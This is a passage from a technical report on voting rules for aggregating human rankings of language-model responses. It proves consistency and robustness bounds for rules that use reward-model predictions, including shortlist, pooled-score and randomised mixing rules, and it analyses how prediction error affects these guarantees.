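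Wrong predictions can make this rule do much worse than plurality, though. Suppose 1,000 raters rank ten responses. Twelve rank A first, and the reward model predicts that A is worth 1 to each of them. The other 988 split their first places evenly among the other nine responses, with 109 or 110 each, and the model predicts that these raters are indifferent, valuing every response at 0.1. F̂ is then 12 for A and at most 11 for any other response, so the rule chooses A. Now suppose the model is wrong about everyone. The twelve are indifferent and the other 988 value A at 0, so A's welfare is 1.2. Another response, B, is the favourite of 110 raters, who value it at 1, and the second choice of the remaining 878, who value it at 1/2. B's welfare is then about 550, so the distortion is about 459, while plurality's can't exceed 51 with ten responses.

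### Letting the number of first places count for more

In that example, the rule chose a response with hardly any support because its predicted first-place welfare was slightly higher than that of responses with nine times as many supporters. A more cautious rule would let the number of supporters decide when the predicted values are close. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues do this with a trust parameter λ between 1 and m:

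1. Find the highest predicted first-place welfare.
2. Make a shortlist of all responses whose F̂ is at least 1/λ of it.
3. Choose the response on the shortlist with the most first places.

If λ is 1, the shortlist contains only the response with the highest F̂ (and any that tie with it), so the rule is the same as the first-place rule. If λ is m, the rule is the same as plurality, because the plurality winner is always on the shortlist. Its F̂ is at least 1/m of its number of first places, and no response can have an F̂ above that number.

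This shortlist rule has consistency at most λm. The proof is the same as before, except that the chosen response's F may be as small as 1/λ times the largest F.

The robustness is at most m³/λ. The plurality winner has at least n/m first places, and there are two possibilities:

- If the plurality winner is on the shortlist, the rule chooses it (or one with equally many first places). The chosen response then has at least n/m first places, which is at least λn/m² because λ is no more than m.
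- If the plurality winner is not on the shortlist, its F̂ is below 1/λ of the highest. But its F̂ is at least n/m², since each of its n/m or more supporters has a predicted utility of at least 1/m for it. The highest F̂ is therefore above λn/m², and the response that has it must have more than λn/m² first places. That response is on the shortlist, so the chosen response has at least as many.

Either way, the chosen response is ranked first at least λn/m² times, and each first place adds at least 1/m to its welfare. Its welfare is therefore at least λn/m³, and no response has welfare above n.

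| Guarantee with ten responses | Consistency, at most λm | Robustness, at most m³/λ |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 (first-place rule) | 10 | 1,000 |
| λ = 3 | 30 | 333 |
| λ = 10 (plurality) | 100 | 100 |

The last row makes plurality look worse than it is. By the sharper count given earlier, its distortion is at most 51, so its consistency and robustness are both at most 51. With ten responses, these bounds give no reason to choose a λ above about 5, because plurality then has a better guarantee whether or not the predictions are right. This comparison covers only what we can prove, since the shortlist rule's actual worst case may be better than its bound.

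The first-place rule's bound is about 5 times better than plurality's bound of 51 if the predictions are perfect, and about 20 times worse if they are arbitrary. In general, these factors are about m/2 and 2m. Based on these numbers alone, we would need to be fairly confident in the reward model before trusting it fully.

In the example with 60 and 40 raters, the F̂ of B is 36 and that of A is 24. A is therefore on the shortlist if λ is at least 1.5, and the rule then chooses it because it has more first places. So even moderate caution loses the whole benefit of the predictions here, although they are accurate. In return, caution improves the worst case for these rankings over all possible utilities, which the exact formula from Caragiannis and colleagues puts at 5.5 if we choose B and 3 if we choose A. The worst case for B is that the 40 raters who rank it first are indifferent and the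 other 60 care only about A.

### Could a cleverer rule do better?

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that any deterministic rule with a consistency of order λm has a robustness of at least order m³/λ, so the tradeoff between the two can be improved only by a constant factor. A case in which every choice is bad shows why. Every rater ranks one response, Z, second. About half of the other responses are niche, meaning that few raters rank them first, and the rest are popular.

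| | Number of responses | First places for each | Predicted utilities of each supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niche | About m/2 | About λn/m² | 1/2 for the favourite and 1/2 for Z |
| Popular | About m/2 | At most about 2n/m | About 2/m each for the favourite, Z and every niche response |
| Z | 1 | 0 | No supporters |

The supporters of a popular response rank it first, followed by Z, the niche responses and finally the other popular ones. A deterministic rule has three options:

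- **Choose Z.** If every rater values only their favourite, Z has zero welfare, so the rule's robustness is unbounded.
- **Choose a popular response.** If the predictions are right, only its own supporters value it, and its welfare is at most about 2n/m × 2/m = 4n/m². The supporters of niche responses alone give Z a welfare of about λn/(4m). The distortion is therefore at least about λm/16.
- **Choose a niche response.** If the predictions are wrong, its supporters may be indifferent, which gives it a welfare of about λn/m³. Everyone else may value Z at 1/2, which gives Z a welfare of about n/2. The distortion is then about m³/(2λ).

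A rule with consistency below about λm/16 therefore has a robustness of at least about m³/(2λ). These bounds are well below the shortlist rule's guarantees, so another rule might improve on those guarantees by a constant factor, which could matter when m is only ten. But the product of consistency and robustness is always of order m⁴, so a better rule cannot change how one grows as the other shrinks.

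### When a few people rank many responses

The worst-case distortion from trusting inaccurate predictions depends on the number of raters, n, as well as the number of responses, m. The first-place rule has a robustness of at most nm, which is below m³ whenever n is below m². *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* gives plurality's distortion as of order m times the smaller of n and m, which is nm when n is at most m. So when there are no more raters than responses, the first-place rule's better consistency comes with at most a constant-factor increase in worst-case distortion over plurality.

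The consistency also improves. At most n different responses can be somebody's favourite, so the sum of F in the proof has at most n terms that aren't zero, and the consistency is at most n when n is below m. Suppose three raters rank eight responses. A closer count with the exact formula gives these guarantees:

| Three raters, eight responses | If the predictions are right | If they are arbitrary |
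|---|---|---|
| First-place rule | At most 3 | At most 17 |
| Plurality | At most 13 | At most 13 |

The first-place rule's distortion reaches 17 when two of the three raters share a favourite but the reward model predicts that the third feels more strongly than both of them together. On those rankings, plurality would guarantee a distortion of at most 5. So relying on the predictions can still make the worst-case distortion much higher for particular rankings, even if the overall worst cases are close.

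Prompts often have few raters. According to *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), at least three people evaluated each message in the OpenAssistant data, and the developers merged their rankings with Ranked Pairs, a voting rule that uses no predictions. It accepts majority preferences one at a time, starting with the largest majority, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted.

But lists of responses are often short too, so there may still be more raters than responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has three to five annotators for each pair of responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) notes that people usually choose from at most four responses. Its Community Alignment data set includes more than 2,500 prompts with at least ten annotators each. With ten raters and four responses, the first-place rule has a consistency of at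 most 4 and a robustness of at most 40, while plurality guarantees 9. The improvement therefore has almost no drawback when a few people each rank a longer list, which is data developers could easily collect, but this isn't true for most of the data sets just described.

### A rule for pooled scores

Both rules so far need a prediction for each rater, but most reward models give each response a single score for all raters. The first-place rule can't use such scores directly, because they don't show how much of a response's value goes to the raters who rank it first.

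If the pooled scores are predictions of total welfare, a simple alternative is to choose the highest-scoring eligible response, where a response is eligible if it has at least n/(2m²) first places. An eligible response always exists because the plurality winner has at least n/m first places. We worked this out for this report and it is not a published theorem, so we give the full proof.

The robustness of this pooled rule is at most 2m³. Whatever the scores, at least n/(2m²) annotators rank the chosen response first, and each of them has utility at least 1/m for it, so its welfare is at least n/(2m³). No response has welfare above n, so the best response has at most 2m³ times the welfare of the chosen one.

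The consistency is at most 2m:

1. Let T be the sum of all raters' utilities for their favourites. As before, T equals the sum of F over all the responses, and no response has welfare above T. Also, T is at least n/m, because each rater's favourite is worth at least 1/m.
2. An ineligible response has fewer than n/(2m²) first places, each worth at most 1. There are fewer than m ineligible responses, so the sum of their F values is less than n/(2m), which is at most T/2.
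3. The F values of the eligible responses therefore add up to more than T/2. There are at most m of them, so at least one has an F, and hence a welfare, above T/(2m).
4. If the scores put the responses in the right order, the rule chooses the eligible response with the highest welfare. Its welfare is therefore above T/(2m), while the best response overall has at most T.

A slightly longer argument gives a better result. Suppose we raise the eligibility threshold to λn/m² first places, with λ between 1 and m. The chosen response then has a welfare of at least λn/m³, so the robustness is at most m³/λ. The consistency is at most 2λm, whatever the size of T. If T is at least 2λn/m, the ineligible responses account for less than half of T, and steps 3 and 4 work as before. If T is smaller, the plurality winner, which is always eligible, has a welfare of at least n/m², which is more than T/(2λm).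 Setting λ = 1 gives a consistency of at most 2m and a robustness of at most m³.

In the worst case, pooled scores that order total welfare correctly are nearly as useful as per-rater utilities. The guarantees with pooled scores are the same as those of the shortlist rule, except that the consistency is twice as large. The barrier of m − 1 also applies, because anyone with per-rater predictions could add them up to get pooled ones.

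The proof uses only the order of the scores, so their zero point, the size of the gaps between them and the value of β don't matter, and most of the problems with turning scores into utilities disappear. A correct guess at the best response would not be enough, because that response may be ineligible, whereas the order also shows which of the eligible responses is best.

When the number of raters is at most 2m², the original bar of n/(2m²) is at most one first place. The rule is then to choose the highest-scoring response that at least one rater ranks first. Every response with a first place is eligible, so step 2 loses nothing. The consistency is at most the smaller of m and n, and the robustness is at most nm. With three raters and eight responses, these are the same formulas as for the first-place rule.

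With two responses, the consistency is 1 because the rule chooses the higher-scoring response if each has a first place, and otherwise chooses the one every rater prefers. But one rater's first place, combined with a mistaken score, can then outweigh every other rater's preference. With five raters, as for some pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the robustness is 9, whereas the distortion of plurality is at most about 2.3. A developer might well prefer to require two first places out of five.

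Even with per-rater predictions, adding them up and using the pooled rule may be better, because the first-place rule ignores how much raters value responses they don't rank first. Suppose 40 raters value A at 0.6 and C at 0.4, 30 value B at 0.6 and C at 0.4, and 30 value C at 0.7 and A and B at 0.15 each. The first-place welfare is 24 for A, 18 for B and 21 for C, so the first-place rule chooses A, as plurality would. But the total welfare is 28.5 for A, 22.5 for B and 49 for C. C has 30 first places, well above the bar of about 6, so the pooled rule chooses C.

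The condition that the scores order the responses by total welfare can fail, because a pooled Bradley–Terry fit orders them by Borda score, and the two orders can differ even with unlimited data. In the earlier example with 60 and 40 raters, the fit happens to give the right answer. Response A beats each of the others 60% of the time, while B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so B has the highest Borda score. But B scores highest because everyone ranks C just below it, not because the 40 raters feel strongly. If the 60 had cared only about A and the 40 had been indifferent, the rankings and the fitted order would not have changed, and the rule would still have chosen B, with a distortion of 5.5.

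### Why voting is harder than some related problems

In metric voting, where a candidate's disutility to a rater is the distance between them, a predicted winner is enough. Berger and colleagues start from a rule that scores each candidate by its number of first places. All raters then continuously reduce the score of their least preferred candidate among those still above zero, and the last candidate to reach zero wins. To use a prediction, Berger and colleagues give the predicted winner extra points at the start and speed up the reductions to match. The number of extra points depends on a confidence parameter δ, which ranges from 0 (no trust) up to, but not including, 1. The consistency is (3 − δ)/(1 + δ) and the robustness is (3 + δ)/(1 − δ).

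With δ = 1/3, for example, the predicted winner gets as many extra points as there are voters. The consistency is then 2 and the robustness is 5, compared with 3 for the best deterministic rule without predictions. If there are only two candidates, the predicted one wins if more than a third of the voters prefer it. If just over a third do, and they are nearly halfway between the candidates while all the others are exactly where the rival is, the predicted candidate's total distance is about five times the rival's. Berger and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule has a better trade-off, even if it receives a prediction of every distance.

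A predicted winner is much more useful when preferences come from distances than when they come from unit-sum utilities, because distances obey the triangle inequality. A voter's distance from one candidate therefore limits how far the voter can be from another. If nobody ranks the predicted winner first but many voters still prefer it to its rivals, these limits restrict how bad it can be. Under unit-sum utilities, a voter's second choice can be worth nothing to that voter, whatever the other voters think, so a rule has to reject the predicted winner if nobody ranks it first.

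The metric rule is a poor choice for model outputs because it belongs to a family that does badly under unit-sum utilities. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) shows that Plurality Matching and Plurality Veto, which have the best possible metric distortion of 3, have a unit-sum distortion of at least order n/m for n raters and m candidates, so it grows without limit as more raters take part. Plurality's unit-sum distortion is of the best possible order, but its metric distortion is 2m − 1, or 19 for ten candidates.

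A trade-off between consistency and robustness is not inevitable in every problem of this kind. In one-sided matching, n people rank n items, and each person receives one. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that with predicted utilities a deterministic rule can have a consistency of 1 and a robustness of n², which is of the best order possible without predictions. The reasoning is short:

1. Take the matching with the highest predicted welfare.
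2. Suppose that nobody in it receives their favourite item. Start with any person, go to whoever holds that person's favourite, then to whoever holds the favourite of that second person, and so on. Eventually this leads back to someone already visited, which closes a loop.
3. If the people in the loop trade, each of them gets their favourite item. This cannot lower the predicted welfare, so there is always a matching with the highest predicted welfare in which somebody receives their favourite.
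4. That person's favourite is truly worth at least 1/n to them, however wrong the predictions are. No matching has a welfare above n, so the distortion is at most n².

In voting, trades cannot repair the predicted best choice, even if it is nobody's favourite, because everyone gets the same response.

Matching also does better than voting when preferences come from distances. *Optimal Metric Distortion for Learning-Augmented Matching on the Line* (Hastings and Richter, 2026) gives a rule for matching people to items when both lie on a line. Given a predicted matching, the rule has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 3, and 3 is the best possible distortion without predictions. The trade-off that Berger and colleagues found for voting holds even with two candidates on a line.

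## Does choosing at random between the two avoid the trade-off?

A deterministic rule has to commit itself to one response. If the predicted best response might be worth nothing, a cautious rule has to reject it every time, even when the prediction is right. A randomised rule can choose it some of the time:

- With probability p, output the response with the highest predicted welfare.
- Otherwise, ignore the predictions and run the best available rule that uses rankings alone.

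We call this the mixing rule. Let W* be the welfare of the best response and D the distortion of the ranking-only rule. The expected welfare is

p × W(predicted best) + (1 − p) × (expected welfare of the ranking-only rule)

If the predictions are right, the first term is pW* and the second can't be negative, so the consistency is at most 1/p. If the predictions are wrong, the first term may be zero, but the second is still at least (1 − p)W*/D, so the robustness is at most D/(1 − p). Counting both terms when the predictions are right improves the consistency slightly, to 1/(p + (1 − p)/D).

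This argument uses only the response that the predictions rank first, so a correct guess at the best response is enough, although it doesn't help a deterministic rule. Pooled scores work as well as per-rater scores, and it doesn't matter how the scores are converted to utilities.

In the earlier example with 900 raters, nine responses have 100 supporters each and the tenth is everybody's second choice. Suppose the tenth is the predicted best, and we toss a coin between it and a plurality winner. If the prediction is right, with a welfare of 410 for the tenth and 10 for the plurality winner, the expected welfare is 210 and the distortion is about 2, compared with 41 for plurality. If the prediction is wrong and every rater values only their favourite, the tenth has a welfare of 0 and the plurality winner has 100. The expected welfare is then 50 and the distortion is 2, whereas always choosing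 the tenth would make it infinite.

For a hundred responses, the best randomised ranking-only rules have a distortion of order √m, which is 10 if we ignore constants. The deterministic rules do far worse on both measures:

| Guarantee with 100 responses | If the predictions are right | If they are arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing rule, p = 0.1 | 10 | 11 |
| Mixing rule, p = 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| Mixing rule, p = 0.9 | 1.1 | 100 |
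| First-place rule (λ = 1) | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Shortlist rule, λ = 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Plurality | 5,001 | 5,001 |

The stable lottery rule's proven guarantee is 20 rather than 10, which doubles the robustness figures for the mixing rule. At p = 0.1, the better formula gives a consistency of 5.3, while the simple bound of 1/p gives 10, which makes the predictions look useless.

Choosing at random does not remove the trade-off entirely. In the example with 900 raters, a rule with a consistency of exactly 1 would always have to choose the tenth response when the predictions favoured it, so its robustness would be unbounded. But with p = 1/2, the mixing rule's consistency is at most twice the best possible, and its robustness is at most twice the ranking-only rule's distortion.

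Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues set randomisation aside because, as they point out, the mixing rule with p = 1/2 trivially achieves the best possible trade-off. They study how guarantees grow with the number of responses, so a factor of two doesn't count and there is nothing left to find. For somebody choosing a rule, the same fact is a strong reason to use this one. Even if the ranking-only half is just plurality, the mixing rule has a consistency of at most 2 and a robustness of at most 10,002 for a hundred responses.

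### Getting a language model to follow a lottery

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) observes that a language model trained on preferences is a randomised voting rule, because it draws its responses from a probability distribution.

Ordinary training doesn't produce the mixing rule, though. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that if the penalty for departing from the original model is negligible, RLHF gives a single response a probability close to one. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem, preference collapse, in which strong optimisation concentrates a model's outputs on a few high-scoring responses even when the reward supports a wider range. Adding the ranking-based and predicted scores wouldn't help, because one response would still have the highest combined score. Always choosing that response is a deterministic rule, so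 the limits from the previous section apply.

The randomness has to be in the model's outputs. One way to do this is to train two models, one for each half of the rule, and pick between them at random for each conversation. Halpern and colleagues mention sampling from several models in this way to preserve diversity. Another way is to keep the penalty and choose scores that produce the desired lottery. If each response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its desired probability to its old one, suitably scaled, the idealised optimum of RLHF described earlier is exactly that lottery. This works for prompts with a ranked list of responses. For other prompts, the developer has to rely on the model generalising.

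### Expected welfare and the response a user sees

The guarantee holds on average over the rule's random draws, but a user sees only one response. With p = 1/2, half of all responses are chosen using the predictions, and there is no limit on how bad those can be. The ranking-only rule may also choose at random. It could guarantee a twentieth of the best welfare in expectation while returning the best response 5% of the time and a worthless one 95% of the time.

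Deterministic rules give a welfare guarantee that holds for every output. The guarantee is very weak for long lists, since the first-place rule ensures only a millionth of the best welfare with a hundred responses. It is stronger for short lists: with four responses, plurality always achieves at least a ninth of the best welfare, while the mixing rule may output a response that nobody values at all. Unit-sum utilities also can't be negative, so a response that would injure someone counts as zero, the same as a useless one. A developer would want to remove dangerous responses before applying any of these rules, especially before drawing at random.

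Over many prompts, the random choices average out. If p = 1/2 and the rule handles 10,000 prompts, the share of outputs that come from the predictions will almost certainly be between 48% and 52%. The guarantee holds for each prompt separately, so it also holds for total welfare.

Errors in the predictions may not average out across prompts. If the errors were unrelated from one prompt to the next, good predictions would make up for some of the bad ones. But if the reward model overrates confident answers on every prompt, about half of the outputs will reflect that bias, however many prompts there are, and the users who mind it most will be worst affected each time. The robustness bound still holds, because it allows for the predictions being wrong on every prompt, but the average outcome may be no better than that bound.

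Randomised rules can also be harder to explain and check. In *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) try to limit this difficulty in the metric setting. Their rule uses the rankings to fix a list whose length doesn't grow with the number of candidates, then picks from it uniformly at random. Its distortion is below 3, the best that a deterministic rule can achieve in that setting. By comparison, the mixing rule is fairly easy to check, since a developer can record which half produced each response.

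### How a stable lottery works

The ranking-only half could be the stable lottery rule described earlier, which half the time picks a response uniformly at random and otherwise picks one from a committee of √m responses. *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduced stable lotteries for electing fair committees.

If n raters fill k seats, a group of n/k raters can reasonably claim one seat. A committee is stable if, for every response outside it, fewer than n/k raters prefer that response to all the members. Suppose 800 raters are split evenly among eight favourite responses, and all of them rank a ninth, Z, second. With three seats, the threshold is 800/3, or about 267 raters. A committee of three favourites is unstable because the other 500 raters prefer Z to every member. A committee of Z and any two favourites is stable because each response outside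 it has only its own 100 supporters. If the rule uses such a committee, it chooses Z with an overall probability of about 22%, whereas a cautious deterministic rule can never choose Z.

Some sets of rankings have no stable committee, but Cheng and colleagues prove that there is always a lottery over committees that meets the condition on average. Ebadian and colleagues give a short version of the proof:

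1. Imagine an opponent who draws a challenger from some distribution over responses. We reply by drawing k committee members independently from the same distribution, and fill any seats left empty by repeats with arbitrary responses.
2. For any rater, the challenger and the k draws are k + 1 draws from one distribution. By symmetry, the chance that the rater strictly prefers the challenger to all the others is at most 1/(k + 1).
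3. On average, at most n/(k + 1) raters therefore prefer the challenger to the whole committee, which is fewer than n/k.
4. So we have a good reply to every distribution the opponent might use. By the minimax theorem for two-player games, there must then be one lottery over committees that works against every challenger.

An algorithm can find such a lottery. It starts with equal weights on all the responses, then repeatedly draws a committee according to the weights and raises the weights of responses that many raters prefer to the whole committee. The committees it draws make up the lottery.

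The uniform half of the stable lottery rule is harder to defend for language models. If ten of the hundred responses are nonsense, the rule outputs nonsense at least 5% of the time. Ebadian and colleagues note that shifting probability from one response to another that every rater prefers does not worsen the distortion. This shift removes the nonsense if the raters are unanimous, but a single careless ranking can prevent it.

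The uniform draw's share, q, can also be smaller than one half. If we enlarge the committee to √(m(1 − q)/q) members, the same proof gives a distortion of at most √m/√(q(1 − q)). With a hundred responses and q = 0.1, the committee has 30 members and the guarantee weakens from 20 at q = 1/2 to about 33. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* includes a version with no uniform draw. Its distortion is of order d when utilities are linear in d features, compared with √d for the paper's best rule.

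The stable lottery rule also needs every rater's full ranking, which few people would produce for a hundred responses. Human feedback mostly consists of scattered comparisons of pairs. Without usable rankings, the fallback is a uniform draw, which has a distortion of at most m. Choosing between this draw and the predictions with p = 1/2 gives a consistency of 2 and a robustness of 200 for a hundred responses. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) uses a similar combination to elect committees. Its rule uses what voters report about their utilities half the time and picks a committee at random otherwise.

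### Short lists

Full rankings are more realistic for short lists, where simpler lotteries work well. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) calculate the best lotteries that depend only on positions in the rankings. For four responses, the best such lottery draws a rater at random and outputs their first choice with a probability of about 72%, their second with 20%, their third with 7% and their last with 0.4%. If raters name only their favourites, outputting a random rater's favourite has a distortion of 3 for four responses and 4 for five.

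The table below combines the best of these lotteries with predictions at p = 1/2. The last row uses the stable lottery rule.

| Responses | Lottery on rankings alone | Mixing rule, predictions right | Mixing rule, predictions arbitrary | Deterministic rule with bounded robustness, predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | At least 1 |
| 3 | 1.87 | 1.30 | 3.7 | At least 2 |
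| 4 | 2.19 | 1.37 | 4.4 | At least 3 |
| 5 | 2.47 | 1.42 | 4.9 | At least 4 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.9 | 40 | At least 99 |

With three to five responses, the lottery that uses only rankings has a better guarantee than any deterministic rule with bounded robustness, even one with perfect predictions. The lottery's guarantee covers only expected welfare, but the comparison suggests that randomising may help more than a reward model's predictions, and randomising needs no new data.

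The table also shows that predictions help less when lists are short. Correct predictions improve the guarantee about tenfold with a hundred responses, but only by a factor of 1.6 with four. Wrong predictions make it twice as bad in both cases.

### What the choice of p expresses

Someone who knew the probability that the predictions are right would have no reason to mix, so p should not be read as that probability. Suppose the predictions pick the best response on 70% of prompts and a worthless one on the rest, while the ranking-only rule averages half of the best possible welfare. Always following the predictions yields 70% of the best possible welfare, mixing equally yields 60%, and ignoring the predictions yields 50%. If the predictions were right on only 40% of prompts, the figures would be 40%, 45% and 50%. Expected welfare is linear in p, so the best p is always 0 or 1, barring a tie.

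In a setting without predictions, *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, 2023) also finds that deterministic rules do as well as randomised ones if utilities come from a probability distribution. This result depends on the paper's measure of success, which is the average of the chosen response's welfare as a share of the best response's welfare. With the inverse ratio, rare and nearly worthless outcomes would dominate the average, and randomised rules could do far better.

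Choosing p between 0 and 1 therefore limits the possible loss for someone who can't say how reliable the predictions are. If we accept a worst case k times as bad as with rankings alone, we can set p to 1 − 1/k. A worst case that is 25% worse allows p = 0.2, twice as bad allows p = 0.5, and ten times as bad allows p = 0.9. With p = 0.5, we lose the same factor, at most two, whether the predictions are right or wrong.

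For a particular set of rankings, we can do better than a fixed p. Ebadian and colleagues (2026) use a linear program to find the lottery with the lowest distortion on given rankings. It took under 150 seconds for 1,000 simulated raters and 60 responses, where an earlier program usually failed to finish in three hours. Their program doesn't use predictions, but adding them is straightforward. Once we set a limit on distortion, the conditions on the lottery are linear, so a similar program can find the lottery with the highest predicted welfare within that limit.

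In the earlier example, three raters rank three responses a > b > c, b > a > c and a > c > b. The best lottery on rankings alone has a distortion of about 1.5. If the reward model predicts that b is best by far and we accept a distortion of 3, the mixing rule can set p to about 0.48, which gives b a total probability of 70%. The tailored lottery can give b 78% with the same worst case.

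## How accurate must the predictions be before they help?

Consistency and robustness cover only predictions that are exactly right or arbitrarily wrong. Real reward models fall in between, and guarantees for them require a measure of error that reflects how a rule uses the predictions. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues define one for the shortlist rule, which includes the first-place rule as the case λ = 1. Their measure is based on first-place welfare, the only predicted quantity that these rules use.

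### The prediction error η

As before, F(a) is the total utility of response a to the raters who rank it first, and F̂(a) is the predicted value of this total. The shortfall of a response is the factor by which its first-place welfare falls below the highest:

true shortfall of a = [max over b of F(b)] / F(a)

predicted shortfall of a = [max over b of F̂(b)] / F̂(a)

A shortfall of 1 means that no response has higher first-place welfare. The prediction error of a response is the ratio of the two, but never less than 1:

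η(a) = max { true shortfall of a / predicted shortfall of a, 1 }

η is the largest η(a) among the shortlisted responses. If η is 3, at least one shortlisted response falls short of the best by a factor three times as large as the model predicted.

Under this definition, some errors don't affect η. If the model predicts half the true value for every rater's favourite, all the ratios stay the same and η is 1. η is also 1 if the model underestimates a shortlisted response relative to the others.

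To bound the distortion, let c be the response the rule chooses, ρ its predicted shortfall, and b the response with the highest welfare. Since c is on the shortlist, ρ is between 1 and λ.

1. As in the consistency proof, W(b) is at most m times the highest F.
2. By definition, the highest F equals F(c) times the true shortfall of c.
3. The true shortfall of c is at most η·ρ.
4. F(c) is at most W(c), so W(b) is at most m·η·ρ times W(c).

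The distortion is therefore at most m·η·ρ. If the predictions are right, η is 1 and ρ is at most λ, which gives the consistency of λm. However wrong the predictions are, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that the true shortfall of the chosen response can't exceed m²/λ, which gives the robustness of m³/λ. Between these two cases, the bound grows in proportion to the error.

In the earlier example with 60 and 40 raters, A has a first-place welfare of 24 and B has 36. Suppose the model predicts that A is worth 0.6 to each of its supporters, when the true value is 0.4, and that B is worth 0.8 to each of its supporters, when the true value is 0.9. The predicted first-place welfare is then 36 for A and 32 for B, so the first-place rule chooses A. The predicted shortfall of A is 1 and its true shortfall is 36/24, so η is 1.5. With three responses, the bound on distortion is 4.5, and the actual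 distortion is 57/24, or about 2.4.

### Where the guarantee stops being better than plurality's

The earlier proof shows that plurality has a distortion of at most m². The bound of m·η·ρ is lower only when η·ρ is less than m, meaning that the chosen response must have more than 1/m of the highest first-place welfare. The plurality winner always has at least 1/m of it.

The table below gives the bounds for ten responses when ρ is 1, as it always is for the first-place rule.

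| η | Guarantee, 10 × η | Compared with plurality's m² = 100 | Compared with plurality's sharper bound of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Better | Better |
| 5 | 50 | Better | About the same |
| 10 | 100 | The same | Worse |
| 100 | 1,000 | Worse | Worse |

The last column is the fairer comparison. Plurality's distortion is at most 1 + m²/2, so the predictions stop improving the guarantee when η·ρ reaches about m/2 rather than m. When few people rank many responses, we can replace m in the bound with the number of responses that somebody ranks first. With three raters and eight responses, the first-place rule guarantees a distortion of at most 3η and plurality guarantees at most 13, so the predictions help when η is below about 4.3.

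These comparisons are between worst-case guarantees, and on a particular prompt less accurate predictions can lead to a better outcome. Suppose 100 raters rank ten responses. A is the favourite of 48 raters and B of 44, and all of these raters value their favourite and C at 1/2 each. The other eight value C at 1. The first-place welfare is 24 for A, 22 for B and 8 for C, but C has the highest total welfare, at 54. If the predictions are right, the first-place rule chooses A, as plurality would, and the distortion is 2.25. Now suppose the model wrongly predicts that A and B are worth only 0.15 to each of their supporters. The predicted first-place welfare of A and B falls to 7.2 and 6.6, so the rule chooses C, the best response, even though η is 3 and the guarantee has weakened from 10 to 30.

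### How close each utility has to be

We can bound η using the errors in individual predictions. Suppose the model's prediction of each rater's utility for their favourite is between 1/(1 + δ) and 1 + δ times the true value. Each F̂ is a sum of such predictions, so it is within the same factor of F. The highest true F can be up to 1 + δ times its predicted value, and the chosen response's F can be lower than predicted by up to the same factor. In the worst case these errors multiply, so η is at most (1 + δ)².

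With ρ = 1, the guarantee is then better than m² if 1 + δ is below √m. This means predicting each rater's utility for their favourite to within a factor of 3.2 when there are ten responses, or 10 when there are a hundred. A model that knows nothing about the raters can reach this threshold. With ten responses, a favourite is always worth between 0.1 and 1, so a prediction of 0.32 for everybody is never wrong by more than a factor of 3.2. But predicting the same utility for everybody gives every vote the same weight, which makes the first-place rule identical to plurality. The predictions start to improve the guarantee only when they contain more information than a single constant.

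If we use plurality's sharper bound instead, the threshold is a factor of about 2.3 for ten responses and 1.5 for four. With four responses, for example, a model that predicts a utility of 0.6 for a favourite whose true utility is 0.4 is at the threshold.

These thresholds assume that all errors push the choice in the wrong direction. Only the totals over each response's supporters matter, so if the model overestimates some supporters' utilities and underestimates others', the errors partly cancel. In that case, η can be close to 1 even if most individual predictions are poor.

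### Choosing the highest predicted welfare

A developer who could put a limit on the error would have less need for a cautious rule. Consider the rule that simply chooses the response with the highest predicted welfare. Let w(a) be the mean welfare of response a, meaning W(a)/n, and let ŵ(a) be its predicted value. If every prediction is within ε of the truth, the chosen response c and the best response b satisfy

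w(b) ≤ ŵ(b) + ε ≤ ŵ(c) + ε ≤ w(c) + 2ε

The middle step holds because the rule chose c over b. The loss in mean welfare is therefore at most 2ε. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026), which studies how to choose between AI policies using a learned simulator, tightens this bound to the error in the predicted difference between the chosen option and the best one. If the model overrates both by 0.1, the errors cancel and there is no loss in welfare.

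Whether an ε of 0.05 is small depends on the number of responses. Under unit-sum utilities, the mean welfares of all m responses add up to 1, so with ten responses the average is 0.1, and a loss of 2ε could be that large. Since the best response has a mean welfare of at least 1/m, the distortion is at most 1/(1 − 2mε) when ε is below 1/(2m). For ten responses, this bound is 1.25 if ε is 0.01 and 5 if ε is 0.04, but the formula gives no bound if ε is 0.05.

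The predictions can be much less accurate and still help if we measure regret, the shortfall in mean welfare, instead of distortion. Choosing the response with the highest predicted welfare guarantees a lower regret than plurality's 1/2 whenever ε is below 1/4. With ten responses, the same rule's distortion bound is lower than plurality's 51 only when ε is below about 0.049.

We can also express the error in relative terms. If each predicted welfare is between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the true one, then

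(1 + δ) w(c) ≥ ŵ(c) ≥ ŵ(b) ≥ (1 − δ) w(b)

and the distortion is at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ). An error of 10% gives 1.2 and an error of 50% gives 3, however many responses there are. The first-place rule can't guarantee less than m − 1 even with perfect predictions, so its caution is expensive if we know that the error is moderate.

But a relative error below 100% is a strong assumption, because it means the model never predicts positive welfare for a response that is worth nothing to anybody. That mistake is what makes this rule's robustness unbounded. The bound of (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) therefore doesn't cover the worst case, while the first-place rule limits the damage when it happens.

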